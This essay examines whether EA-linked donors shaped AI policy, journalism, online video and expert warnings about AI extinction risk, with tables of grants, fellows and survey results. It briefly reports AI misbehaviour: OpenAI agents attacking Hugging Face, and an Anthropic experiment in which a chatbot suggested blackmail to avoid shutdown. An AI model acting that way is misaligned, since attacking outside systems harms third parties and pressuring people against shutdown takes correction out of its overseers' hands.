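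New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. It takes effect in January 2027. Encode supported it, but the bill's co-author Alex Bores is a computer scientist who needed less help with the subject than most legislators. There is much less evidence in this case that funded groups affected the final text.

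Politico claimed in 2023 that researchers affiliated with EA "largely dominate" the British government's work on advanced AI, but it gave no names or numbers. The government paid for its AI Safety Institute itself, though people move between the institute and EA-funded organisations. Geoffrey Irving, for example, was its chief scientist before he led Resolution, which Coefficient Giving funds. But a Labour government kept the institute, which a Conservative government had created, and this suggests that its support doesn't depend on a few early enthusiasts. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute and shifted its focus further towards crime and national security. The institute tests models but can't stop a company from releasing one.

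The table grades the evidence that EA-funded groups had each kind of influence.

| Case | Access | Agenda | Outcome | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 executive order | Strong: RAND supplied drafts | Strong for section 4 | Moderate: the White House was likely to act anyway | Revoked in January 2025 |
| Federal licensing | Strong: about 40 staffers saw a RAND scientist's plan | Moderate: a Senate framework included licensing, but its link to the plan is unproven | None | Never became law |
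| SB 1047 | Strong: two of three sponsors | Strong: both houses passed it | None | Vetoed in 2024 |
| SB 53 | Strong: at least one sponsor | Strong: the text covers loss of control | Moderate: opponents weakened it | In force |
| RAISE Act | Moderate | Moderate | Weak | Signed; takes effect in January 2027 |
| UK institute | Moderate: shared staff and contacts | Moderate | Weak: the state created and funds it | Operating, with a narrower remit |

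### Losing to people with better access

EA-linked donors do not appear to control AI policy, which has gone against them since January 2025. According to Forlini, the Trump administration has tried to prevent new regulation because it fears losing ground to China and a fall in the stock market. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that David Sacks, who had by then left his White House post, and Mark Zuckerberg played a key part in persuading Trump not to sign an executive order on AI in May 2026. With direct access to the president, the two men had more influence that week than the fellows in Senate offices.

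Safety groups have done better at blocking legislation. In 2025 they joined labour unions, child safety groups and right-wing populists to defeat a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. Most of those allies would have disliked the technology industry even without EA money. Blocking a law in Congress is also much easier than passing one, so this victory is weak evidence that safety groups could get their own bill enacted.

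Critics can fairly answer that temporary influence still matters. Some ideas from Biden's order have also lasted beyond its cancellation. The order required companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and SB 53 uses the same threshold. The federal institute created after the order still exists as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

### What lawmakers said in 2026

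Lawmakers' interest rose sharply after OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and again after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September. In an Intelligencer account quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, said he used to struggle to get their attention. In September he planned to meet one representative in Washington, and about six members came, "frantically asking a bunch of questions", such as how much time was left. Soares's institute had had EA-linked donors for years without attracting this much attention from lawmakers, so the events must explain most of the change.

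Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, was already worried about AI. According to Mowshowitz, he took up the subject after reading *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Soares wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. EA-linked money has supported both authors' institute, which connects donors to Casar fairly directly. But a book persuades by its arguments, and a member of Congress can reject them if he finds them weak.

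At a Senate hearing on rogue AI that autumn, senators mostly cited events as their reasons. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, brought a slide about Hugging Face. One observer, whose notes Mowshowitz reproduces, wrote that every senator knew details of the attack and wanted tougher liability for developers and new legislation. One senator asked whether Congress should make it illegal for AI systems to build their own successors. Another argued that China would also stop systems it couldn't control, so the United States wasn't really in a race. The observer was delighted, and Mowshowitz shares his concerns, so the account may overstate how united the senators were.

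The witnesses included Daniel Kokotajlo, whose AI Futures Project gets money from Jaan Tallinn's fund, and the heads of two organisations that test AI models. Years of grants had helped to produce people who could explain the attack when senators wanted to hear about it. The grants did influence the agenda, but that influence depended on the attack happening.

Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican whom Trump has endorsed, introduced a bill at the end of June that would require companies to report dangerous capabilities and security breaches. This was weeks before OpenAI's disclosure, so he wasn't simply reacting to the attack. In July he co-sponsored another bill, which would make leading companies keep the ability to shut down their models. Lobbyists told Irwin that Moran was quietly nudging other Republicans towards a firmer position on safety. Moran rejected that description and said lawmakers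 decide their policies for themselves. Politicians usually say this, so it is weak evidence, and Transformer, which published the interview, gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving. Still, nothing in Irwin's report connects Moran's June bill to a donor.

### Can funded advocacy backfire?

Anton Leicht argues in *The Flood* that political donations for AI safety could harm the cause they are meant to help. Only a handful of groups in Washington can absorb large donations of this kind, and they mostly share one strategy. If newly rich employees of AI companies all give to those few, Leicht expects the spending to look like a single faction's project, provoke opponents and scare politicians away from the subject.

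Leicht's main example is the Great American AI Act, a draft of nearly 300 pages that Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, presented in 2026. It would have turned the strictest state rules on frontier AI into federal law and strengthened the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In exchange, it would have overridden many state laws on AI development, as the industry has long wanted. He thinks a movement devoted to preventing catastrophe should at least have been tempted by this deal.

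Instead, prominent safety groups rejected the draft. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group connected to Public First, ran adverts against Trahan that linked the loss of state laws to civil rights violations, murders and school shootings, and left out what the draft would do for safety. Leicht thinks the groups had two reasons for rejecting it. They expect to get a better deal later, as voters care more about AI. They have also tied themselves to the broad alliance that beat the moratorium, and most of its members would never give up state laws for narrow rules on frontier models. He worries that the next politician with an unorthodox idea for making AI safer may now expect safety groups to run adverts against them rather than discuss the idea.

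Leicht admits that he liked the draft and that it was probably never going to pass, so the adverts may have done little harm. The groups may even have been wise to be patient, since Congress became much more interested after the attack on Hugging Face. The money he worries about comes mainly from Anthropic and its staff, not from Moskovitz or Tallinn. But the older donors share some responsibility for how narrow the field is. Good Ventures has been unwilling to fund some kinds of right-of-centre AI advocacy, which leaves fewer groups that Republicans would naturally trust.

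If Leicht is right, politicians from both parties should be getting more reluctant to propose AI safety bills that the established groups haven't approved. There is little sign of that yet. In October two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, floated a bill that combined parts of Moran's proposals, and Moran told Irwin he was looking at it.

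## Has the money shaped what people read and watch about AI?

EA-linked donors pay the salaries of reporters at some of the best-known newsrooms in the United States and Britain. Campaigners who share the donors' fears also pay popular YouTube channels to talk about AI. These payments are easy to document, but it is much harder to tell whether they have changed what people read and watch about AI.

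### Who pays the reporters?

Money from these donors reaches newsrooms mainly through the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which grew out of an EA organisation called Training for Good. Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, an entry in a database of AI safety grants, records $26.0 million from 11 funders since 2022. Coefficient Giving gave 89% of it and Jaan Tallinn 8%. Most of the rest came from the EA Infrastructure Fund ($593,334) and the Future of Life Institute ($150,000).

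Nearly two-thirds of the total came from a single grant. Coefficient Giving gave Tarbell $999,000 in 2023, $5.3 million over the next two years and $16.8 million in February 2026, according to *Who Paid the Journalists Who Demanded Jensen Huang Resign?*, a hostile commentary by Amuse on X that uses the same database. Even if Coefficient Giving gave all of the $5.3 million in 2025, that would be only 1.3% of the $409 million in grants that its main lists show for that year. But it would be about five times the low estimate of the organisation's public-facing spending, which is roughly $1 million, so that estimate is probably too low.

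Tarbell's best-known programme is a one-year fellowship. Fellows take a three-month course and then work as reporters for nine months at an outlet such as NBC News, Bloomberg, Time or the Guardian. For 2027–28, Tarbell offers each fellow $75,000 to $135,000, depending on experience and city, according to Tarbell Center for AI Journalism's *Fellowship*. The number of fellows rose from seven in 2024 to 16 in 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*, and Amuse on X counts 24 at work in late 2026. Tarbell offered this last group $60,000 to $110,000 each, so their salaries cost between $1.4 million and $2.6 million a year.

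Tarbell also pays for individual stories, with grants of up to $20,000. Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch* puts the average at more than $7,600 a story and calls the result an "AI Fear Factory". But *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that Tarbell's grants came to about $400,000 over four years. At $7,600 each, that would pay for about 50 stories, or roughly one a month.

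In October 2026, Tarbell promised newsrooms at least $10 million by the end of 2027 (first reported in Tani, 2026, *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*). The first two grants were $250,000 for an NPR team that covers power and influence, and $480,000 for *Machine Gods*, a twice-weekly show that Kevin Roose and Casey Newton make with NPR. Newsrooms keep editorial control, but Tarbell sets priority subjects. These include investigations of leading AI companies and their lobbying, and reports on AI incidents, China, jobs, and AI's "transformative potential" (Roush, 2026, *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism*).

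### Can the donors influence the stories?

Tarbell says it has two firewalls, one between its donors and its work and another between itself and the newsrooms. It publishes the names of donors who give more than $10,000 and asks its partners to disclose its support. People at Bloomberg, NBC News and Vox Media said that fellows answer to the outlet's own editors, though none would discuss the arrangement on the record (Tani, 2025, *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*).

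One case tested these rules in autumn 2025. A fellow at NBC News reported that OpenAI had made legal threats against nonprofits that criticised it. OpenAI complained privately to NBC about who had paid the reporter, not about the reporting. One of the groups in the story, the Future of Life Institute, was also a Tarbell donor. NBC then added a disclosure. The institute has supplied less than 1% of Tarbell's recorded income, so it probably could not dictate a story, but NBC should have told readers about the connection from the start.

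Cillian Crosson, Tarbell's director, said it was "telling" that OpenAI attacked the reporters instead of addressing what they had found. Naina Bajekal, a spokesperson for Coefficient Giving, said it was not involved in coverage decisions. She is a former executive editor of Time, which has hosted four fellows. Tani accepts that fellows have produced real scoops, including some critical of Anthropic. He still advises editors to think twice before taking reporters from an organisation with a point of view on the story, when trust in the media is at a record low. His outlet, Semafor, briefly had a fellow and ended the arrangement without publishing any of the fellow's work.

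Donors can influence coverage without interfering with any story if they can affect who becomes a reporter. Tarbell tests and interviews applicants before any newsroom meets them, and it designs the course they take. It says it chooses people for "journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, not ideological alignment". But it also advertises on the EA Forum. In its post there, *Applications for the 2026 Tarbell Fellowship are open*, Tarbell describes the ideal applicant as someone "thinking deeply about the implications of transformative artificial intelligence", and says that journalists can lead the public debate and "drive engagement with specific policy proposals".

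Open Philanthropy was just as frank about its aims. In its description of the 2023 grant, which Longterm Wiki's *Training for Good* reproduces, it presents the fellowship as part of its work on "growing and empowering the community" of people focused on global catastrophic risks. A funder with that aim wants more reporters who take the danger seriously, and it can get them without seeing their drafts.

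Such reporters may also be better at the job. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher who directed $10,000 to Tarbell through Manifund, says its fellows read the papers, ask critical questions and make fewer factual errors than their senior colleagues. He is a supporter, so his praise is weak evidence by itself, but anyone can check the fellows' published articles for errors.

Tarbell has more direct control over the outlook of Transformer, the publication it owns. Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* states a belief in a "non-negligible chance" that AI will soon reshape society, with possible dangers on the same scale. Transformer says its funders neither choose nor review its stories, and promises to disclose the relationship when it covers them. Its readers know its premise in advance, unlike someone who comes across a fellow's article in a general newspaper.

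### What do the fellows write about?

The Washington Examiner reviewed the 2025 fellows' articles and found that safety and regulation were among their most frequent subjects. Its examples include chatbots that might encourage self-harm or eating disorders, leaks of sensitive data, deepfakes, cheating, biased models and data centres' energy use. Only one example, models that pursue their own ends while misleading users, comes close to the loss of control that the donors fear most.

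That list fits poorly with two of the critics' claims, that the donors were paying for stories that raise fear of extinction and that their money drew attention away from present harms. Most of the stories are about chatbots and fraud, and the donors funded many reporters who covered present harms. The examples better fit a broader complaint that the fellowship makes news about AI more negative.

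The Examiner's review can't establish that complaint because it has no comparison group. Reporters without a fellowship also write about deepfakes and cheating. A fair comparison would pair each fellow with a colleague on the same beat at the same outlet, and have readers classify their stories by subject and tone without knowing which reporter was the fellow. It would also need to include stories the fellows wrote before they joined, since Tarbell may pick people who already cover AI critically.

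The critics' best argument is about the amount of AI coverage rather than its tone. When an outside donor pays for an AI reporter and the newsroom must pay for everyone else, AI is likely to get a larger share of the news, even if every fellow writes exactly what a staff reporter would have written. NBC News, for example, took on its fellow a month before it announced major layoffs. Technology companies subsidise newsrooms too, though not usually to report on AI. Axios' *OpenAI, Microsoft fund $10M Lenfest Institute AI local news project* (2024) describes money for engineers and software that help local papers use AI.

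### The coverage of Jensen Huang

The latest accusation against Tarbell concerns a story that has little to do with extinction. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, resigned on 12 November 2026 after newspapers reported on his relationship with a woman they linked to Chinese intelligence. Nvidia reinstated him less than two weeks later, and the *Wall Street Journal* backed away from key parts of its spy reporting, according to Freedom Bunker's *Follow The Money* (2026), a partisan account. Transformer's editor had called for Huang's resignation on 9 November. Amuse on X found that four Tarbell fellows at four outlets published articles about the affair the next day. Two of the articles quoted the same expert, whose think tank lists Coefficient Giving and Tallinn's fund among its supporters. Five of the first 11 episodes of *Machine Gods* were about the story.

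The donors have a conflict of interest here. Anthropic wants tighter limits on selling chips to China, Nvidia opposes them, and Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's former stake in Anthropic now supports their philanthropy. Disclosure only partly solves the problem. A note under each article can tell readers who paid that reporter, but someone who sees the same expert quoted in two newspapers can't easily find out that the expert and both reporters share a funder.

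The dates are much weaker evidence of a campaign. Huang admitted to the affair on 8 November, so every reporter who covers Nvidia had a reason to write about it over the next two days. The *New York Times* broke the story on 29 October under six bylines, none of them a Tarbell fellow's. Kevin Bass, who mapped the funding, counted 16 articles on the affair from fellows at seven newsrooms, but that number means little unless we know how many their colleagues wrote. Freedom Bunker itself concedes that no grant record ties money to a particular article or episode.

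### Paying YouTubers

Campaigners turned to online creators partly because their earlier efforts had mostly failed to reach the public. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now work on AI safety, found that people ranked existential risk last among possible concerns about AI, behind job losses and the effect on human relationships. The *Washington Post* investigated the new approach in an April 2026 article, which The Philadelphia Inquirer reprinted as *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*.

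ControlAI, a British nonprofit, is the clearest example of how payment can enlarge an audience. The videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026 had drawn just over 8,000 views in total. One paid collaboration in 2025 drew 1.6 million, and an episode it sponsored of SciShow, YouTube star Hank Green's science channel, drew 1.8 million. Few of those viewers would have seen ControlAI's message without the sponsorship. But the *Post* reports neither the fees nor the names of ControlAI's donors, so its article doesn't show that Moskovitz or Tallinn funded these deals.

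Green took the sponsorship, but he told the *Post* that he leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us", and that he wants his viewers to hear a range of views. He pointed to unsponsored interviews on his personal channel, including some with critics of the AI companies' hype. A viewer who saw only the sponsored episode wouldn't have learned any of this.

The Future of Life Institute runs a larger scheme, a digital media accelerator that has funded 30 projects since 2025. The institute says it plans to spend $100,000 a month on it, or $1.2 million a year, which is about 7% of the institute's total expenses in 2024. The Frame Fellowship in Berkeley trained a dozen or so experienced creators for eight weeks and required 60% of their content in that time to be about AI's impact on society. Posts about automation at work counted as well as posts about catastrophe, and one fellow,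 Janet Oganah, writes mostly about jobs.

Creators also have reasons unrelated to donors for frightening people. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel called Species, told the fellows about a video he had made on an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped at first. Spartz then found a detail about murder deep in Anthropic's paper and replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder". The video reached 10 million views, about three times as many as the two ControlAI videos combined. Any ambitious YouTuber might have tried the same title. The industry's allies have also courted influencers, with warnings about China.

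### A book and a film

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. EA-linked donations to their institute helped them spend years developing the book's argument. That is a form of influence, but a different one from paying for publicity. Many reviewers still found the book unconvincing, according to Weiss-Blatt.

One favourable review appeared in The Argument, a centre-left magazine that had received $1 million from Open Philanthropy in June 2025 for journalism on "abundance, progress, and economic growth". The Washington Examiner treats this as part of a pattern, but the grant could have been meant to pay for the review only if Open Philanthropy hid its purpose. Green's interview with one of the authors was not sponsored.

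The 2026 documentary *The AI Doc* follows its co-director Daniel Roher, who is about to become a father, as he asks experts whether AI will destroy his child's future. Its trailer has had 5.8 million views on YouTube. Weiss-Blatt traces the idea for the film to Tristan Harris, who co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, but she doesn't name an EA-linked donor who paid for the film. The producers said that Harris approached them about generative AI after ChatGPT came out. They watched his presentation *The AI Dilemma* and decided to make their next project about AI. Harris appears in the film, which ends with his call to action.

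The Future of Life Institute had given Harris's centre $500,000 for policy work and "messaging cohesion within the AI X-risk community". Few grants better fit the critics' claim that donors pay a network to coordinate what it says. Advocacy groups of all kinds agree on common messages, and the grant's stated purpose doesn't include a film. But Weiss-Blatt says the film presents Harris as a neutral guide between optimists and pessimists, and viewers who see him that way would want to know about the grant.

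Weiss-Blatt also accuses the film of leaving false claims unchallenged. Her best example is the experiment that Spartz used. When Roher asks whether anyone taught the model to blackmail people, Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research replies that it "learned to do that on its own". She objects that Anthropic's researchers put the model under strong pressure and tried hundreds of prompts before getting this result. Ladish's answer may be literally true, since the researchers set up a situation rather than training the model to commit blackmail. But it leaves out how hard they worked to produce the behaviour, which viewers need to know to judge how worrying it is.

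Her second example is the claim by Connor Leahy, an AI safety campaigner, that selling a sandwich is more heavily regulated than developing AI. She replies that laws on fraud, discrimination, privacy and consumer protection already cover AI. She's right, but most of those laws deal with what a product does to people rather than how a company builds and tests it. Her third example is a claim by the journalist Karen Hao that data centres might leave people without drinking water. Weiss-Blatt places Hao among the film's voices on AI ethics. If Hao's claim is misleading, the film was careless with alarming claims from more than one camp.

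The interviews also include critics of longtermism such as Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, two enthusiasts for faster progress, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. One reviewer whom Weiss-Blatt quotes thought the first half resembled an "overlong advertisement for the technology". The interviewer may simply believe whoever he is talking to, which would explain why the film seems like propaganda to one side and advertising to another.

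### How much of the coverage did money buy?

The table covers only channels that someone pays for directly, starting with those where the payer has most say over the subject.

| Channel | Payer | Amount | Known reach | Who decides the content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsored videos | ControlAI | Fees not in the *Post*'s report | 1.6 million and 1.8 million views for two videos | The creator, on the sponsor's subject |
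| Media accelerator | Future of Life Institute | $1.2 million a year planned | 30 projects | Creators, once the institute has chosen their project |
| Transformer | Mainly Coefficient Giving | Not separated from Tarbell's other income | Aims at decision-makers | Its own editors, from a stated point of view |
| Newsroom grants | Tarbell | $10 million by the end of 2027 | Two grants so far, both linked to NPR | The newsroom, though Tarbell sets priority subjects |
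| Fellowships | Tarbell | $1.4–2.6 million a year in salaries (estimate) | 24 reporters | The newsroom's editors, after Tarbell has screened and trained the reporter |

Much of what people see about AI risk fits none of these rows. OpenAI announced that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic published the blackmail experiment. News outlets covered Dario Amodei's essay because he runs one of the world's most valuable AI companies, and President Trump's posts calling the danger a hoax because he is president. That coverage didn't need donor money. Jacob Coxon's resignation announcement had about 30 times as many views as the two ControlAI videos together, though a view on X can be much shorter than one on YouTube.

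Other coverage falls between the two. Nobody pays a newspaper to report on the Hugging Face investigation or to interview Soares about his book, but donors have supported the experts behind both stories.

Counting articles about AI by main subject could help separate these influences. The count would cover the shares about extinction, jobs, privacy and business, starting before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. If funded reporters drove the coverage of extinction, its share should rise most at the outlets that host them, and only after they arrive. If events and famous people drove it, the share should jump at most outlets at about the same time, then fall as outlets turned to other news. A rise in the number of articles about extinction wouldn't be enough to show either influence, because coverage of every aspect of AI grew after ChatGPT.

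Most of this funding began after the open letters of spring 2023 had made extinction a news story around the world, so it can't have shaped that first wave of coverage. Open Philanthropy's first recorded grant to the Tarbell fellowship dates from September 2023. The institute's accelerator and ControlAI's paid collaborations came two years later, and Tarbell's newsroom grants only in October 2026. The main exception is Open Philanthropy's support for Kurzgesagt, which began in 2021 but wasn't specifically for videos about AI. If donors shaped the first wave, they must have done it mainly through the people journalists quoted.

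## Do the experts who warn of extinction depend on the money?

If donors spread the fear of extinction by paying experts, we would expect most of the prominent people who warn of extinction to have relied on EA-linked money before they spoke out, and experts without such money to be much less worried.

### The idea before the donors

The idea is decades older than effective altruism. Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, said in a 1951 lecture that thinking machines would soon overtake people and that we should expect them to take control at some stage. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener called the dominance of the machine a catastrophe and warned that it came nearer as machines grew more capable (quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety*). In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good, who had broken codes with Turing during the war, argued that a machine cleverer than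 any person could design an even cleverer one, and so on, in an "intelligence explosion", a possibility that still worries researchers. The first such machine, he wrote, would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. This was seven years before Peter Singer's essay on the drowning child and 42 years before GiveWell opened.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom did most to turn these scattered remarks into a subject people could work on full-time. In 2000, Yudkowsky helped found what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He first wanted to speed up AI, but within a few years he turned to its dangers. The internet entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins provided the first funding, and Peter Thiel later became a major donor. Jaan Tallinn began giving around 2010, but Open Philanthropy didn't make its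 first grant to the institute until 2016.

In a 2002 paper, Bostrom described badly designed superintelligence as a threat to human survival. In 2005 he opened the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford with money from James Martin, a wealthy author of books on computing. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which Elon Musk and Sam Altman recommended, came out in 2014, the year before Open Philanthropy started to fund work on AI.

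The fear predates the donors, but they may have made it more common, because hardly anyone worked on the problem for half a century after Turing's lecture.

### Ten experts and their money

The table covers seven prominent people who warn of extinction and three who doubt the danger. "None known" means only that no such grant is public.

| Person | When they took their position | EA-linked money | Which came first | Other interests |
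|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Early 2000s | Tallinn from about 2010, Open Philanthropy from 2016 | Concern | Sells a book on the danger |
| Stuart Russell, UC Berkeley | Raised the question in his 1995 textbook, warned the public in 2014 | $5.6 million for his research centre in 2016, about $11 million in 2021 | Concern | Books on AI |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | February 2015 | $30 million for OpenAI in 2017 | Concern | Runs an AI company |
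| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Co-wrote a paper on AI accidents in 2016 | Open Philanthropy adviser by 2017, EA-linked investors in Anthropic from 2021 | Too close to tell | Large stake in Anthropic |
| Dan Hendrycks, Center for AI Safety | By 2021 | Open Philanthropy fellowship during his PhD, grants to his centre from 2022 | Probably EA | Advises AI companies |
| Yoshua Bengio, University of Montreal | 2023 | About $2.4 million for his institute in 2017, support for his new nonprofit in 2025 | Money | Runs that nonprofit |
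| Geoffrey Hinton, University of Toronto | 2023 | None known | Concern | Worked for Google until 2023 |
| Yann LeCun (sceptic) | By 2015 | None known | Not applicable | Meta until 2025, then his own AI company |
| Andrew Ng (sceptic) | 2015 | None known | Not applicable | Invests in AI start-ups |
| Melanie Mitchell, Santa Fe Institute (sceptic) | 2019 | None known | Not applicable | Books on AI |

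Hendrycks fits the critics' account best. He has credited 80,000 Hours, the EA careers organisation, with steering him towards AI safety, and donors then paid for part of his training and most of his centre. Without the movement he might well have worked on something else.

Bengio's case is harder to judge because Open Philanthropy funded his institute six years before he began warning about AI, as the critics would predict. But he shared the grant with colleagues, and the institute received far more from Canadian governments and companies. He also remained publicly unworried for most of those six years, and he says ChatGPT and its successors changed his mind. The grant may have made him more familiar with the arguments, but it clearly didn't persuade him at the time.

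Hinton's warnings are the hardest for the critics to explain. He left Google in 2023 to speak freely, and no donor is known to have paid him. According to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, he told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was not unreasonable, and that nobody knows how to estimate it.

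People closer to the money do tend to be more alarmed. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists personal estimates of the chance of "doom": more than 95% from Yudkowsky, more than 80% from Hendrycks, 50% from Holden Karnofsky, 46% from Paul Christiano, a former adviser to Open Philanthropy, 20% from Bengio and 10–20% from Hinton. The first four have the longest ties to EA funding, and their estimates are at least twice as high as Bengio's and Hinton's, although not everyone on the list means the same thing by doom.

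But the same pattern would appear if alarmed people were the most likely to apply for the money. And an estimate of 10–20% is low only compared with the others. Vitalik Buterin, who gave money instead of receiving it, puts the risk at 10%, well below the estimates of several people such donors support. The highest estimate on the list, 99.9%, comes from Roman Yampolskiy, who works at a public university.

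LeCun puts the risk at less than 0.01%. He spent more than a decade at Meta, which opposed California's SB 1047 and had an obvious interest in the public not fearing AI. Anyone who discounts Hendrycks's opinion because of his grants should also discount LeCun's because of his employers. Hinton and Mitchell are probably the least compromised people in the table, and they disagree with each other, so excluding the experts with a financial interest doesn't settle the argument.

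Some of the most alarming recent statements came from AI company employees. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, said that the odds of extinction within a decade were over 10% and that the company still had no plan for controlling superintelligence, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Some readers took this for marketing ahead of Anthropic's IPO. Zvi replies that the companies discourage their staff from talking about extinction, and that the most worried employees often have to resign before they can. This is a good answer to the charge that the companies want the fear to spread, but a weaker one to the charge against donors, because Hubinger worked at Yudkowsky's institute before he joined Anthropic.

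Palisade Research, which Tallinn's fund supports, has filmed 22 current and former employees of the leading AI companies and published 12 of the interviews. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more, and Geoffrey Irving of Resolution, which Coefficient Giving funds, compares it to a coin toss. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and admits they aren't representative. Mary Phuong, also of Google DeepMind, invites viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI lab pays her.

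### The two letters of 2023

The Future of Life Institute published its letter in March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. The letter asked every laboratory to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and more than 30,000 people eventually signed it. They included Bengio, Russell and Musk, who had incorporated a rival to OpenAI that month. Buterin had supplied most of the institute's wealth, and Moskovitz and Tuna very little.

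The Center for AI Safety followed in May with a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The centre depended much more directly on the main EA donors. Open Philanthropy had given it about $5 million in late 2022, and FTX's bankruptcy lawyers later said that FTX had paid it $6.5 million that year. The centre's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* page explains that experts found it hard to voice their concern about the most severe risks, and that the short text was meant to make this easier.

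Hinton and Bengio signed the statement on extinction risk from AI, as did leaders of the main AI companies. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* names Altman, Daniela Amodei of Anthropic and Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind among the signatories. LeCun didn't sign.

Nobody has shown that a donor paid anyone to sign either letter, and many of the signatories were too rich or too eminent to need a grant. Hinton had already explained his fears to the *New York Times* four weeks before the second letter appeared. But EA-linked money paid for the staff who drafted the second letter, collected the names and released them on one day, which turned hundreds of separate opinions into one news story. This may be the clearest case of a small sum from these donors changing what the public heard.

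A list of signatures also reveals nothing about the people who were asked and refused, or who were never asked.

### What AI researchers say when someone asks them

Surveys can reach those people. Müller and Bostrom (2016) reported an early one from Bostrom's Oxford institute in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. The typical respondent expected an even chance of human-level AI by 2040–2050. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, runs the best-known series. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists four editions, with 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in December 2024. AI Impacts published the results of the latest edition in September 2026.

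In 2023 Grace's team wrote to every author it could contact who had published at one of six leading AI venues in the previous year, about 20,000 people, rather than choosing experts itself. It offered payment and described the subject only as "the future of AI progress". Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that 15% took part, compared with 17% in 2022. Each person answered one of three versions of a question about the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the version.

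In the latest edition, the response rate fell to 10%. The median for the general version of the question rose from 5% to 10%, and the average was 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Across all three versions, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%. The doubling of the median overstates the change, because people prefer round numbers and a median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a small share of respondents change their answers.

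Open Philanthropy and Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The published paper also acknowledges help from Tallinn and Coefficient Giving's Alexander Berger. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace answers that her team has little reason to please anyone because money for this work has been easy to find, and that much of the money pays respondents, to make the sample less biased. Readily available funding from two like-minded donors is a weak safeguard against bias, so it is better to look for bias in the results.

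Worried researchers may have been keener to answer. In the latest edition about 760 people gave a 10% chance or more, which is only 4% of those invited. If everyone who ignored the invitation thought the risk was lower, the headline figure would be far too high. In 2023 Grace tested for this by looking only at respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of superhuman AI, and their median was also 5%. People with little interest in a subject are unlikely to fill in a questionnaire to promote it. About 95% of those who started the 2023 survey finished it, so few can have quit when extinction came up.

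The results don't always suit the funders. In 2023, 55% of respondents said that people's concerns about AI came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding the research. In the latest edition, 83% said the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, but only 43–46% said the same of powerful AI with the wrong goals.

The timing is also a problem for the critics' argument. Between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, ChatGPT came out, both letters appeared and extinction became a news story. The average probability researchers gave to "extremely bad" outcomes fell from 14% to 9% in that time, while their estimate of when machines would outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier. Researchers apparently reacted more to the technology than to the campaign.

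Surveys with no obvious link to EA donors are hard to compare with those that have one, because they mostly ask different questions. A team led by Cian O'Donovan at University College London surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers and asked them to name their main concern in their own words. Only 3% named existential risk, according to Portfolio. AI Impacts points out that the response rate was 4%. Researchers can also believe that AI might cause extinction and still name something else as their main concern.

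In 2023, the polling firm Generation Lab asked 216 computer science professors where AI would end up, and found 72% optimistic and 17% pessimistic. In October 2026, the technology publication Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, about 30% thought it very plausible that self-improving AI would become a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33% thought it somewhat plausible. Nearly half still expected AI's overall effect to be good. AI Impacts found similar views in 2023, when 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but most gave disaster at least a 5% chance.

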